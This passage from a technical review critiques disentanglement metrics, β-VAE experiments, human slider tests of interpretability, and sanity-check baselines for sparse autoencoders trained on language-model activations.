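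The simplest test used a code of random numbers unrelated to the factors, which should score about 0. With as many coordinates as factors, MCC was about 0.3 with one coordinate for every ten samples, 0.83 with one for every two, and about 0.95 with one for every sample. DCI was moderately too high when samples were scarce. R² stayed near 0 because Joshi and colleagues calculated it on samples they had not used to train the probe.

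They attribute the high MCC to chance. In n samples, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of around 1/√n in one direction or the other. MCC picks the best match among m coordinates, which raises the expected value to about

√(2 ln m / n).

This explanation accounts for only part of the reported figures. Joshi and colleagues list an observed score of 0.83 and a predicted one of 0.48, which corresponds to 10 coordinates and 20 samples. They suggest that the formula's predictions are too low for such small samples. But even with so few samples, the largest of ten chance correlations averages less than 0.57, so something else must have raised the score. The software may have fitted the code to the factors before correlating them, which would let it overfit.

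The formula also does not support their conclusion that the ratio of coordinates to samples determines the error. One of the language models they mention has codes with 4,096 coordinates. With 8,192 samples, the ratio is again one half, but the formula gives only 0.05. With 400 samples, it gives 0.20. Noise can therefore inflate MCC in wide codes, but 0.83 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

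### When correlation changes the verdict

A score for an encoder should not depend on how strongly the factors happen to be correlated. To test this, Joshi and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and varied the correlation ρ between factors. In one of their examples, each coordinate contains its own factor plus a smaller amount ε of another:

c₁ = z₁ + εz₂, c₂ = εz₁ + z₂

The correlation between each coordinate and its own factor, and so the MCC of this pair, is

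(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, this is 0.89 for uncorrelated factors, which is high for coordinates that contain the wrong factor at half strength. It rises to 0.99 when ρ = 0.9 and approaches 1 as the factors become perfectly correlated. The MCC of mixed codes also approached that of perfectly separated codes in the experiments, especially when there were many factors.

Joshi and colleagues state this limit for linear mixtures in general, but it has exceptions. If a and b were continuous factors with equal variance, the MCC of the code (a + b, a − b) would fall from 0.71 to 0.5 as their correlation rose toward 1. The coordinate a − b would then record only the small difference between the factors, which correlates only weakly with either one.

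When two factors are almost identical, a mixture of them is almost identical to each, so a score near 1 is in one sense right. But if researchers take the score as evidence that the encoder has separated the factors, and then use the encoder on data in which the factors are less correlated, a coordinate that seemed to record shape may turn out to respond to color as well.

MIG errs in the opposite direction, giving a perfectly separated code a lower score when the factors are correlated. The score fell from about 0.8 out of 1 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. In the two-pixel images, if 90% of the spots on the right are light and 90% of those on the left are dark, brightness carries 0.53 bits of information about position. The gap for the perfect code (a, b) therefore falls from 1 to 0.47, although the encoder has not changed.

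DCI distinguished the separated codes from the mixed ones better than MCC did, but it fell close to 0 for even moderate mixing, so a low score does not distinguish a moderately mixed code from a useless one. DCI also fell below 1 for a perfect code when one factor was the cube of another. A probe that can fit curves may predict either factor from either coordinate, and so divide the importance between the two coordinates. A linear probe would not, because each factor has a coordinate that predicts it exactly.

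### More coordinates than factors

Codes usually have more coordinates than the researchers have factors. Joshi and colleagues made wider codes by adding linear mixtures of the same five factors, and kept the number of samples at 1,000. Every coordinate still mixed several factors, but DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

This probably happens because a few of the 50 random mixtures of five factors consist mostly of one factor. The probe can rely on those few, and DCI gives little weight to coordinates that the probe hardly uses. This would also explain why the problem was absent in another test with 20 factors and 40 coordinates, since one factor seldom dominates a random mixture of 20. A wide code may therefore get a high DCI score when only a few of its coordinates are fairly pure.

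MCC had the opposite problem when each factor had several coordinates to itself: it was too low. With two coordinates per factor, the code contained the sine and cosine of each factor. With more, each coordinate represented one interval of the factor's range. All the factors could be recovered and none were mixed. DCI stayed near 1, but MCC was about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor and about 0.65 with ten, because it matches each factor with a single coordinate and ignores the rest.

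This disagreement comes from the definitions. Higgins and colleagues would accept such a code because each part of it responds to only one factor, but anyone who requires a single coordinate per factor, as MCC does, would reject it. Adding simple copies of a coordinate was the only kind of widening that left MCC, DCI and R² unchanged.

### Missing factors

An encoder may also omit factors. Joshi and colleagues tested encodings that kept only some of ten independent factors, each in its own coordinate. MCC was 1 even when only one factor was kept, because it averages only over matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, to about 0.5 with five of the ten.

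The paper's account of DCI contradicts itself. In the main experiment, the disentanglement score fell steadily as the encoder dropped more factors. But an appendix proves that the score should stay at 1, and presents the same experiment as an example of DCI failing to penalize missing factors. In the proof, no coordinate is important for a missing factor, so that factor drops out of the average.

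The contradiction probably comes from the rescaling in the first step of DCI. In Eastwood and colleagues' definition, the importances for every factor add up to 1, even if the probe cannot predict that factor at all. If each missing factor's importance is spread evenly over the remaining coordinates, the disentanglement score with ten factors is 0.86 when one is missing, 0.35 when five are missing and 0 when nine are missing. The appendix skips the rescaling, so the importances for a missing factor are close to 0 and have no effect, but the experiment's results fit the rescaled version.

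For the last code in the earlier table, which contains only a, DCI is 0 with rescaling and 1 without it. Papers that use DCI should state which version they calculated and also report informativeness, since it falls in both versions.

A code loses no information by omitting a factor that the remaining factors determine. When the missing factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1. But when it depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, no score showed that the code still contained all the information. Even the curved probe failed to recover the missing factor from the other two.

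### Checks that help

Joshi and colleagues recommend also computing every score for a random or constant code with the same number of coordinates, samples and factors. If MCC is 0.6 for the encoder and 0.5 for random numbers, the encoder is only slightly better than random. This check works whatever causes the inflation, so it does not depend on their disputed formula. They also advise against trusting MCC when there are fewer than ten samples per coordinate, though according to their formula the number of samples matters much more than the ratio of samples to coordinates.

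They consider MCC, DCI and R² reliable when the factors are independent and the code has one coordinate for each. For correlated factors, they prefer R². For codes with more coordinates than factors, they trust no single score and suggest using several, along with a comparison code that has as many coordinates as factors. In most tests, MCC stabilized with about 100 samples, while DCI and R² often needed 500 or more.

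Joshi and colleagues judged the scores by four properties: whether they are unaffected by correlation between factors, respond to the loss of factors that matter, are unaffected by extra coordinates, and are near 0 for noise. R² did best and fully met the first and last. But none of the four properties directly requires a score to distinguish mixed coordinates from separate ones, which R² cannot do. With correlated factors, R² can show that the information is present, but researchers need another test to check whether single coordinates have separate meanings.

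With constructed codes, every error can be attributed to the score, but such codes do not show how often these errors occur with trained encoders. Joshi and colleagues call for a systematic study of that question. Their test also leaves out factors with only a few possible values, such as an object's shape, and encoders whose output is partly random, such as those of variational autoencoders, the models for which Chen and colleagues designed MIG.

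## The β-VAE: what large experiments and human users showed

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose training adds noise to the codes and penalizes precise codes. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced VAEs to generate new data, but the codes' coordinates sometimes line up with factors of variation even though training uses no labels. The β-VAE strengthens the penalty to encourage this alignment. In later large experiments, its success depended heavily on the random starting weights, and researchers could not reliably pick out the good runs without labels.

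### The objective, term by term

For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate. During training, the coordinate's value is a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder has to rebuild the input from these draws. After training, researchers usually skip the random draws and use the means as the code.

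Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained the two networks together to minimize

loss = reconstruction error + β × Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the distribution of the noisy code is from a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate). With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE.

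A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds no penalty, but it is pure noise, so the decoder learns to ignore it. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.3, and making it ten times more precise adds another 2.3. Extra precision is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than β times the penalty it adds.

### What a higher β costs

The six-pixel images from the section on autoencoders show the effect of β. Their background component has a variance of 9, and the component for the animal's ears has a variance of 5. If the encoder and decoder are linear and the reconstruction error is half the squared difference, a component stays in the code only when its variance exceeds β. Each component that stays has an average squared error of β, so the total squared error is 2 at β = 1 and 4 at β = 2. At β = 6 the code no longer includes the ears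 and the error is 11, and above β = 9 the code is empty.

Higgins and colleagues saw similar losses in nonlinear networks. Raising β often separated the factors better, but it blurred the reconstructions and could remove factors that change the pixels only slightly. Separation was best at intermediate values, because a code with too little capacity has to mix factors. The right value also varied widely, and they used β = 4 for simple shapes and β = 250 for photographs of faces.

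Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced the trade-off to two parts of the penalty:

average KL term = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the mutual information between the input x and its noisy code z. The second part measures how much q(z), the distribution of noisy codes over the whole data set, differs from the standard normal p(z), whose coordinates are independent. Only the second part pushes the coordinates toward independence, but a higher β penalizes both parts, so the code also loses information about the input.

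Kim and Mnih's alternative, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds a penalty only for dependence between coordinates. It separated factors better than the β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. They point out that independence alone is little evidence of disentanglement, since a code of pure noise also has independent coordinates. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) proposed another remedy. They start training with a very tight limit on the information in the code and gradually relax it. The encoder can then learn the factors one at a time, starting with the one that most improves reconstruction.

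### Why coordinates line up with factors

In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) found that VAEs favor separated codes because the encoder adds noise to each coordinate independently, a simplification that designers had made for convenience. The reconstruction error does not favor a separated code over a rotated one, and neither does the standard normal distribution, which is the same in every direction.

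Their example is a linear decoder that turns a code (x, y) into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the code then causes an average squared error of

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²,

where 50 and 3 are the sums of the squared weights on x and y. The KL term limits the total precision, so suppose that it fixes the product σₓσᵧ at 1. The best choice is to make x precise and leave y noisy, which gives an error of 24.5. If the encoder rotates the code by 45° and the decoder undoes the rotation, the weights become 30.5 and 22.5. Both coordinates now matter about equally, so neither can be left noisy, and the lowest possible error is 52.4.

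Training therefore favors codes in which some coordinates affect the output much more than others. Rolínek and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the loss, that small changes in different coordinates move the best decoder's output in perpendicular directions. The VAE behaves much like PCA near each input.

To test the explanation, they trained a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated across coordinates. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background, the ordinary β-VAE scored 0.33 on a variant of the mutual information gap (MIG). The version with correlated noise scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the altered β-VAE kept the rest of the objective unchanged.

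The mechanism favors directions that change the pixels by different amounts, and these are not necessarily the factors. If two factors have equally strong, perpendicular effects on the pixels, every rotation of the coordinates gives the same error. Moving a shape sideways and moving it up might be such a pair, and diagonal coordinates would then give the same error as horizontal and vertical ones.

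### Which factor stayed the same?

Higgins and colleagues also introduced a score for factor disentangling:

1. Choose a factor, such as size, and generate many pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same size, while their other factors vary at random.
2. Encode both images, take the absolute difference in each coordinate, and average these differences over the pairs.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell from the averages which factor the pairs had in common. Its accuracy on new batches is the score.

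If one coordinate tracks only size, its average difference is 0 whenever size is the shared factor, so the classifier can easily identify that factor. On dSprites, the β-VAE scored 99.2%, compared with 61.6% for the ordinary VAE and 45.8% for the raw pixels. PCA scored 84.9%, although Higgins and colleagues note that its directions generally do not match the factors.

A code that omits a factor can still get a perfect score. Suppose an encoder for the two-pixel images outputs only the position a. The average difference is 0 when the pairs share position and about 1 when they share brightness, so the classifier can tell the two cases apart even though the code contains no information about brightness. Kim and Mnih found a trained β-VAE that did not encode the shapes' rotation and still scored 100%.

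They proposed a stricter version that generates many images with the same value of one factor, rescales the coordinates to a common spread, and finds the coordinate that varies least. The classifier receives only the index of that coordinate. For the code that contains only a, the index is always the same, so the score drops to 50%, which is chance.

Neither version reliably detects mixing. In the code (2a + b, a − 2b), both coordinates depend on both factors, but the first varies less when position is fixed and the second varies less when brightness is fixed, so both scores are 100%. The MIG of this code is 0, because each coordinate alone determines both factors. A β-VAE with β = 4 can therefore score 99.2% on dSprites in one paper and 0.33 out of 1 in another that uses a score related to MIG.

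### Why the data cannot settle the matter

In 2018 a group led by Francesco Locatello questioned whether any method could find the factors from unlabeled data alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing their joint distribution. The previous section gave the simplest case, a rotation of two normally distributed factors. Other distributions need only a detour:

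1. Convert each factor to its percentile.
2. Replace the percentile with the value of a standard normal variable at the same percentile.
3. Rotate the resulting values.
4. Reverse the first two steps.

Two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, can be mixed by converting them to standard normal variables, rotating those by 45° and converting back. The factors (0.5, 0.5) stay at (0.5, 0.5), while (0.84, 0.5) becomes about (0.76, 0.76), so changing only the first factor changes both mixed coordinates. The mixed coordinates are still independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images equally often, so no amount of unlabeled data is enough to tell which pair of coordinates is the "true" one.

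Under the theorem, a method can still succeed in practice, but only if it has a built-in preference for some codes over others and that preference suits the data. The independent noise in a VAE supplies such a preference, but whether it suits a given data set has to be tested.

### Twelve thousand models

To see how well such preferences work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods, including the β-VAE and FactorVAE, with six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. All the models had the same network design and ten coordinates. The data sets were dSprites, three variants with added color or noise, and three image collections, one each of cars, toys and simple 3D scenes.

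The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. No method was consistently best, so when a paper compares two methods using a few runs of each, the difference it finds may come mostly from the seeds.

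The study also found that a stronger penalty generally made the coordinates of the noisy codes less dependent on one another, as intended. But for most methods the means, which researchers normally use as the code, became more dependent. One likely reason is that heavy noise can hide a relationship between the means.

Choosing a good model without labels proved difficult because reconstruction error, the KL term and other label-free quantities had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues then took the setting that scored best with one seed, trained with it under another seed, and checked how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model.

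| Where the setting came from | Same score | Different score |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Different data set | 59.3% | 54.9% |

The top left figure requires labels for the data set being studied. A researcher with unlabeled data would have to borrow settings from another data set, which is only slightly better than picking at random. Even with a good setting, the researcher would have no way to recognize a bad seed.

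Disentangled codes are also supposed to make later tasks easier to learn. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the factors from the codes, then dividing their accuracy with 100 training examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a better ratio. They did give higher accuracy on dSprites, but some of the scores partly measure how much information a code contains, which would also raise accuracy. Few of the models separated the factors well, so the experiment provides little evidence about codes that do. It also did not test whether people find such codes easier to understand.

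### Pairs that share factors

The theorem assumes unlabeled data, so extra information can get around it. The easiest kind to obtain is a pair of images known to have something in common, such as two frames of a video in which only one object has moved. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) considers pairs that share a random subset of factors, where the learner is not told which ones. It proves that, under certain technical assumptions, such pairs determine the separated code.

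The two-pixel images show why training on pairs helps. A light spot and a dark spot on the right share their position, and they differ in only one coordinate of the code (a, b) but in both coordinates of the mixed code (a + b, a − b). A training method that minimizes the number of coordinates that change within a pair will therefore favor (a, b), although both codes fit the individual images equally well.

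The same pairs also help with choosing a model. Models selected using only the pairs, without any factor labels, did well on a range of later tasks. The paper left tests on real data with unobserved factors to future work.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what different kinds of information can and cannot guarantee about disentanglement, then tested their predictions in experiments. They covered labels for some of the factors, pairs of images that share a known factor, and pairs in which one image is known to have more of some factor than the other. A few labels can also help after training, as the work on correlated factors in the previous section found.

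### Newer variants

Much recent work tries to soften the trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction, which *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) still describes as a drawback of the β-VAE. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) trains a single model over a range of β values, with sharp reconstructions at low values and codes that should be better separated at high values. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) adds a term that controls how information is distributed over the coordinates, not just how much the code contains.

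In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) let training adjust β along with the network's weights. They compared the resulting model with a β-VAE on four image datasets with known factors. MPI3D and Isaac3D show robot arms, and Falcor3D shows a living room under changing light. In each cell below, the first figure is for the β-VAE and the second is for L-VAE.

| Data set | β | Reconstruction error | β-VAE score | MIG |
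|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 2 / 1.39 | 25.0 / 21.1 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| MPI3D | 2 / 1.05 | 15.3 / 10.8 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Falcor3D | 4 / 2.34 | 105.2 / 98.0 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Isaac3D | 2 / 0.95 | 17.1 / 13.0 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.17 |

L-VAE reconstructed the images more accurately every time, but its MIG was never higher. Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from learning a lower β. When Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues trained an ordinary β-VAE with the learned value, its reconstruction error was close to L-VAE's on every data set except dSprites. They also used labels to select the best run of each method and did not report variation between seeds in the results table, so small differences in scores mean little.

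Their results only partly support the advice to set β above 1. On dSprites, raising β from 1 to 2 improved all six disentanglement scores but doubled the reconstruction error, from 12.5 to 25.0. On MPI3D, the same change raised the error by about a third without consistently improving the scores, and lower values of β tended to do better. The scores in the table can also diverge widely. On Falcor3D, the β-VAE scored 0.92 on its own measure and 0.07 on MIG, a pattern that mixed codes such as (2a + b, a − 2b) would produce.

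### Simulated galaxies

Scientists often know some of the factors behind their data. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, built a VAE called Aux-VAE that uses this knowledge. It reserves one coordinate for each known factor and trains that coordinate to match the factor's value. The remaining coordinates store the other information the decoder needs, which need not be disentangled.

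Aux-VAE was tested on simulated telescope images of galaxies, each generated from five factors: brightness, radius, two measures of distortion by gravity, and telescope blur. The score divides a factor's largest correlation with any coordinate by the sum of its correlations with all coordinates. With all five factors supplied during training, Aux-VAE scored 0.88 and an earlier method that also used them scored 0.65. The β-VAE, which did not use them, scored 0.48.

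Aux-VAE's advantage over the β-VAE is unsurprising, because the score tests for the same factors that Aux-VAE was given in training. The comparison with the earlier method is fairer. However, a code that puts all the factors into one coordinate can get a perfect score, as it can with MIG. A second score measures how much better the best coordinate predicts each factor than the second-best does. It ranked the three methods in the same order but has the same weakness.

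A more convincing test added noise to the unreserved coordinates of the codes. When Aux-VAE was given all five quantities, the noise left the reconstructions unchanged. When it was given only the brightness and the blur, the noise damaged them badly. The information missing from the reserved coordinates was therefore in the unreserved ones, where the decoder used it even though it was unlabelled. Ganguli and colleagues plan to test the method on real data.

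### People at the sliders

All of these scores compare codes with a list of factors, on the assumption that people would find a matching code easy to understand. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this assumption on people. Participants tried to make an image match a target by moving sliders, one for each coordinate of the code, and saw the image change immediately. Someone who knows what each slider does should need only a few moves. The test requires no factor labels, so it also works on data whose factors are unknown.

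The main experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, 15 people worked with dSprites and another 15 with curves made of a straight line plus a wave. Everyone used three models with five sliders each: a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. A match required 90% agreement, and participants could skip a target after 30 seconds.

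| Data | Model | DCI | MIG | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1 | 1 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1 | 1 | 83% | 4.0 |

For both kinds of data, ranking the models by people's success gave the same order as ranking them by DCI or MIG score. This is only modest support for the scores, because each ranking had just three models and the sizes of the differences do not match. On dSprites, the VAE's MIG was barely above the autoencoder's, yet people matched more than three times as many targets with the VAE. Even with perfectly separated factors, people failed on a quarter of the dSprites targets.

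The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but people found the one for dSprites much harder to use, and interviews suggest why. One participant quickly found separate sliders for the slope and height of the curves, while another, working with dSprites, found that two sliders moved the shape diagonally. The account by Rolínek and colleagues would allow this if horizontal and vertical movement change the pixels equally.

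Ross and colleagues also ran a more passive test, in which another 60 people saw examples of what a coordinate does and judged whether its value in a new image was low, medium or high. This test did not clearly distinguish the models. In one version with the curves, people were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. The interviews showed that participants matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge as low, medium or high, because a full turn brings a shape back to where it started. Papers on VAEs often present similar rows of pictures as evidence that a coordinate has a meaning, so this result is a reason for caution about them.

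### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used handwritten digits, which have no list of true factors. It had 105 participants, 15 for each of seven models, and a match required 75% agreement. When the models had five coordinates, people matched 38% of the targets using the autoencoder and 40% using the ordinary VAE. They matched 62% with a β-TCVAE, which penalizes dependence between coordinates as FactorVAE does, and 73% with a β-TCVAE also trained on digit labels.

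The labeled version had a separate control for choosing the digit, which all ten interview participants mentioned, so its success is partly due to the labels. The main evidence that unlabeled training helps people is the gap between 38% and 62%. With 15 people per group, that gap is suggestive but falls well short of the strict significance threshold that Ross and colleagues set to account for their 435 statistical tests.

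The analysis left out anyone who matched none of the seven targets, which probably made the autoencoder look better than it was. In the versions with ten coordinates, this removed 58% of the people who used the autoencoder but only 12% of those who used the labeled model. Counting them as failures would lower the autoencoder's rate from 35% to about 15%, and the labeled model's from 71% to about 62%.

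Participants could match an image without understanding the code. Those who could make no sense of the sliders moved them one at a time and watched the agreement figure rise. This strategy works better if the decoder can produce only a narrow range of images, and the β-TCVAE rebuilt real digits less accurately than the autoencoder. The test did not penalize this inaccuracy because the targets were the decoder's own outputs. Ross and colleagues reply that the labeled model rebuilt digits better than the unlabeled β-TCVAE and was still easier to use.

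The interviews provide more direct evidence of understanding. On average, 20% of participants could name a given coordinate of the autoencoder. At least 80% could name each coordinate of the labeled model with five coordinates, and several people independently chose similar names, such as "rotation" and "rotate". Nobody claimed to understand that model completely, and ratings of understanding were lower when the model had ten coordinates instead of five.

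*Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) includes the slider task in its review of methods and recommends combining it with other tests on real data. The task would be hard to use with most current networks, whose codes have many more coordinates. Ross and colleagues suspect that limits on working memory make a code with 100 coordinates impossible to understand unless only a few coordinates matter at a time.

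## Sparse autoencoders on language models

Researchers design sparse autoencoders (SAEs) so that only a few of a code's many coordinates are active, or nonzero, at a time. They hope that each coordinate stands for one concept. An SAE for a language model takes as input an activation, the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one of its layers. Unlike most autoencoders, it produces a code that is wider than its input. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. These SAEs turn 2,304 numbers into a code with 73,728 coordinates, of which only about 160 are active for a typical token.

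### Three concepts in two neurons

Sparse autoencoders widen the code because of the superposition hypothesis, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. Researchers call these concepts the model's features.

Suppose two neurons have to represent the concepts "dog", "past tense" and "French". The network can give them three directions, 120° apart:

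dog = (1, 0), past tense = (−0.5, 0.87), French = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. An SAE with three coordinates can still separate the concepts. Each coordinate is the ReLU of the dot product between the activation and one of the directions. For "dog" alone, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the code is (1, 0, 0).

If "dog" and "past tense" occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right concepts at half their strength. If all three concepts occur together, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none occurs. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts occur at once.

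A real SAE has to learn the directions. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Wx + b) from the activation x. Its decoder adds up one direction per coordinate, each multiplied by that coordinate's value, to produce the reconstruction x̂. The standard training loss is the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The second term penalizes active coordinates, which keeps most of them at zero but also makes the active ones too small. For a single feature of strength 1, the value that minimizes the loss is 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 if λ is 0.2. Newer designs control the number of active coordinates in other ways. TopK keeps the k highest values for each token, BatchTopK keeps the highest values across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each coordinate. A fourth design, Matryoshka, trains nested groups of coordinates to capture both broad and narrow concepts.

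### Descriptions, probes and edits

Korznikov and colleagues recount that early studies of small language models found coordinates for DNA sequences and legal terms, and that later work extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of coordinates by hand, so researchers rely on automated tests. Many of these are part of SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. Besides reconstruction, Korznikov and colleagues used three of them:

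- **Descriptions.** A language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a coordinate and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model sees the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the coordinate, and predicts which ones do. The score is its accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.
- **Sparse probing.** For a concept such as positive sentiment, researchers find the coordinate whose average value differs most between examples with and without the concept. They then train a probe on that coordinate alone. Guessing again gives 0.5.
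- **Edits.** A test called RAVEL checks whether changing the code can change one fact about a subject and leave others alone. Researchers encode the token "Paris", replace some coordinates with their values for "Tokyo", and decode the result. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

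A good description score means a language model can predict when a coordinate is active, which is narrower than a person understanding what the coordinate does. The editing test is closer to the intervention that the third claim about interpretability requires, but it does not test coordinates one at a time, because training selects which coordinates to replace and may select many. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first task and succeed completely at the second.

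### Recovering known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so none of these tests can compare an SAE with them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activations whose features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 coordinates and set the target number of active ones to 20.

In one version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the features.

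The second version was more realistic, with the most common features active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of which were common features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, much as two image autoencoders with equal reconstruction error can arrange their classes differently.

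The failure rate may not carry over to language models. The artificial data had one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs for Gemma used one active coordinate for every 14. If Gemma's features are that sparse, they interfere with one another less than the artificial ones did.

### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what an SAE could learn:

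- **Frozen decoder.** Each coordinate keeps a random output direction. The encoder still learns when to activate it.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each coordinate responds to a random direction in the input. Training sets only its threshold and its output direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The output directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, an angle of about 37°. The encoder is free to learn.

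They chose the last baseline after noticing how little ordinary training moved the directions. 5% of the way through one run, an SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started.

The table gives average results over three runs for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one coordinate | Probing, five coordinates | Editing |
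|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On the description test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, but the scores they cite for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from two different baselines, and neither does well on every test. The frozen decoder is nearly as good as the trained SAE at probing, but at editing it barely beats an edit that does nothing. Across two models and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

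The baselines' results mean different things depending on which part is random. The description and probing tests depend only on when coordinates are active, which the encoder determines. Two of the baselines have a trained encoder, so their good results show that these tests reveal little about the decoder's directions. The frozen encoder is the baseline that tests whether random activity looks meaningful, and only about 30% of its coordinates had description scores above 0.7. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance, probably because almost any concept will correlate somewhat with some of the 73,728 random coordinates.

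The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within its reach is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but they assume that a direction has to match the feature exactly. Taking all directions as unit vectors, 0.8 times a random starting direction plus 0.6 times a feature perpendicular to it satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the model's features under this constraint, which may explain the high editing score. Raising the required similarity to the starting direction to 0.95 lowers the highest possible similarity to such a feature to 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68.

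Editing scores also depend on the layer and model. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and had a probing score of exactly 0.50, yet it scored 0.49 for editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE of the same design. Because this useless baseline scored nearly as high as the trained SAE, the editing test cannot show that either has found the model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test.

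### How precise the benchmarks are

Small gaps between SAEs' scores may also be noise. David Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). In the original sparse probing test with one coordinate, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 to count as reliably different. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which makes their comparison somewhat more precise. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 data sets instead of five, needed a difference of only 0.004.

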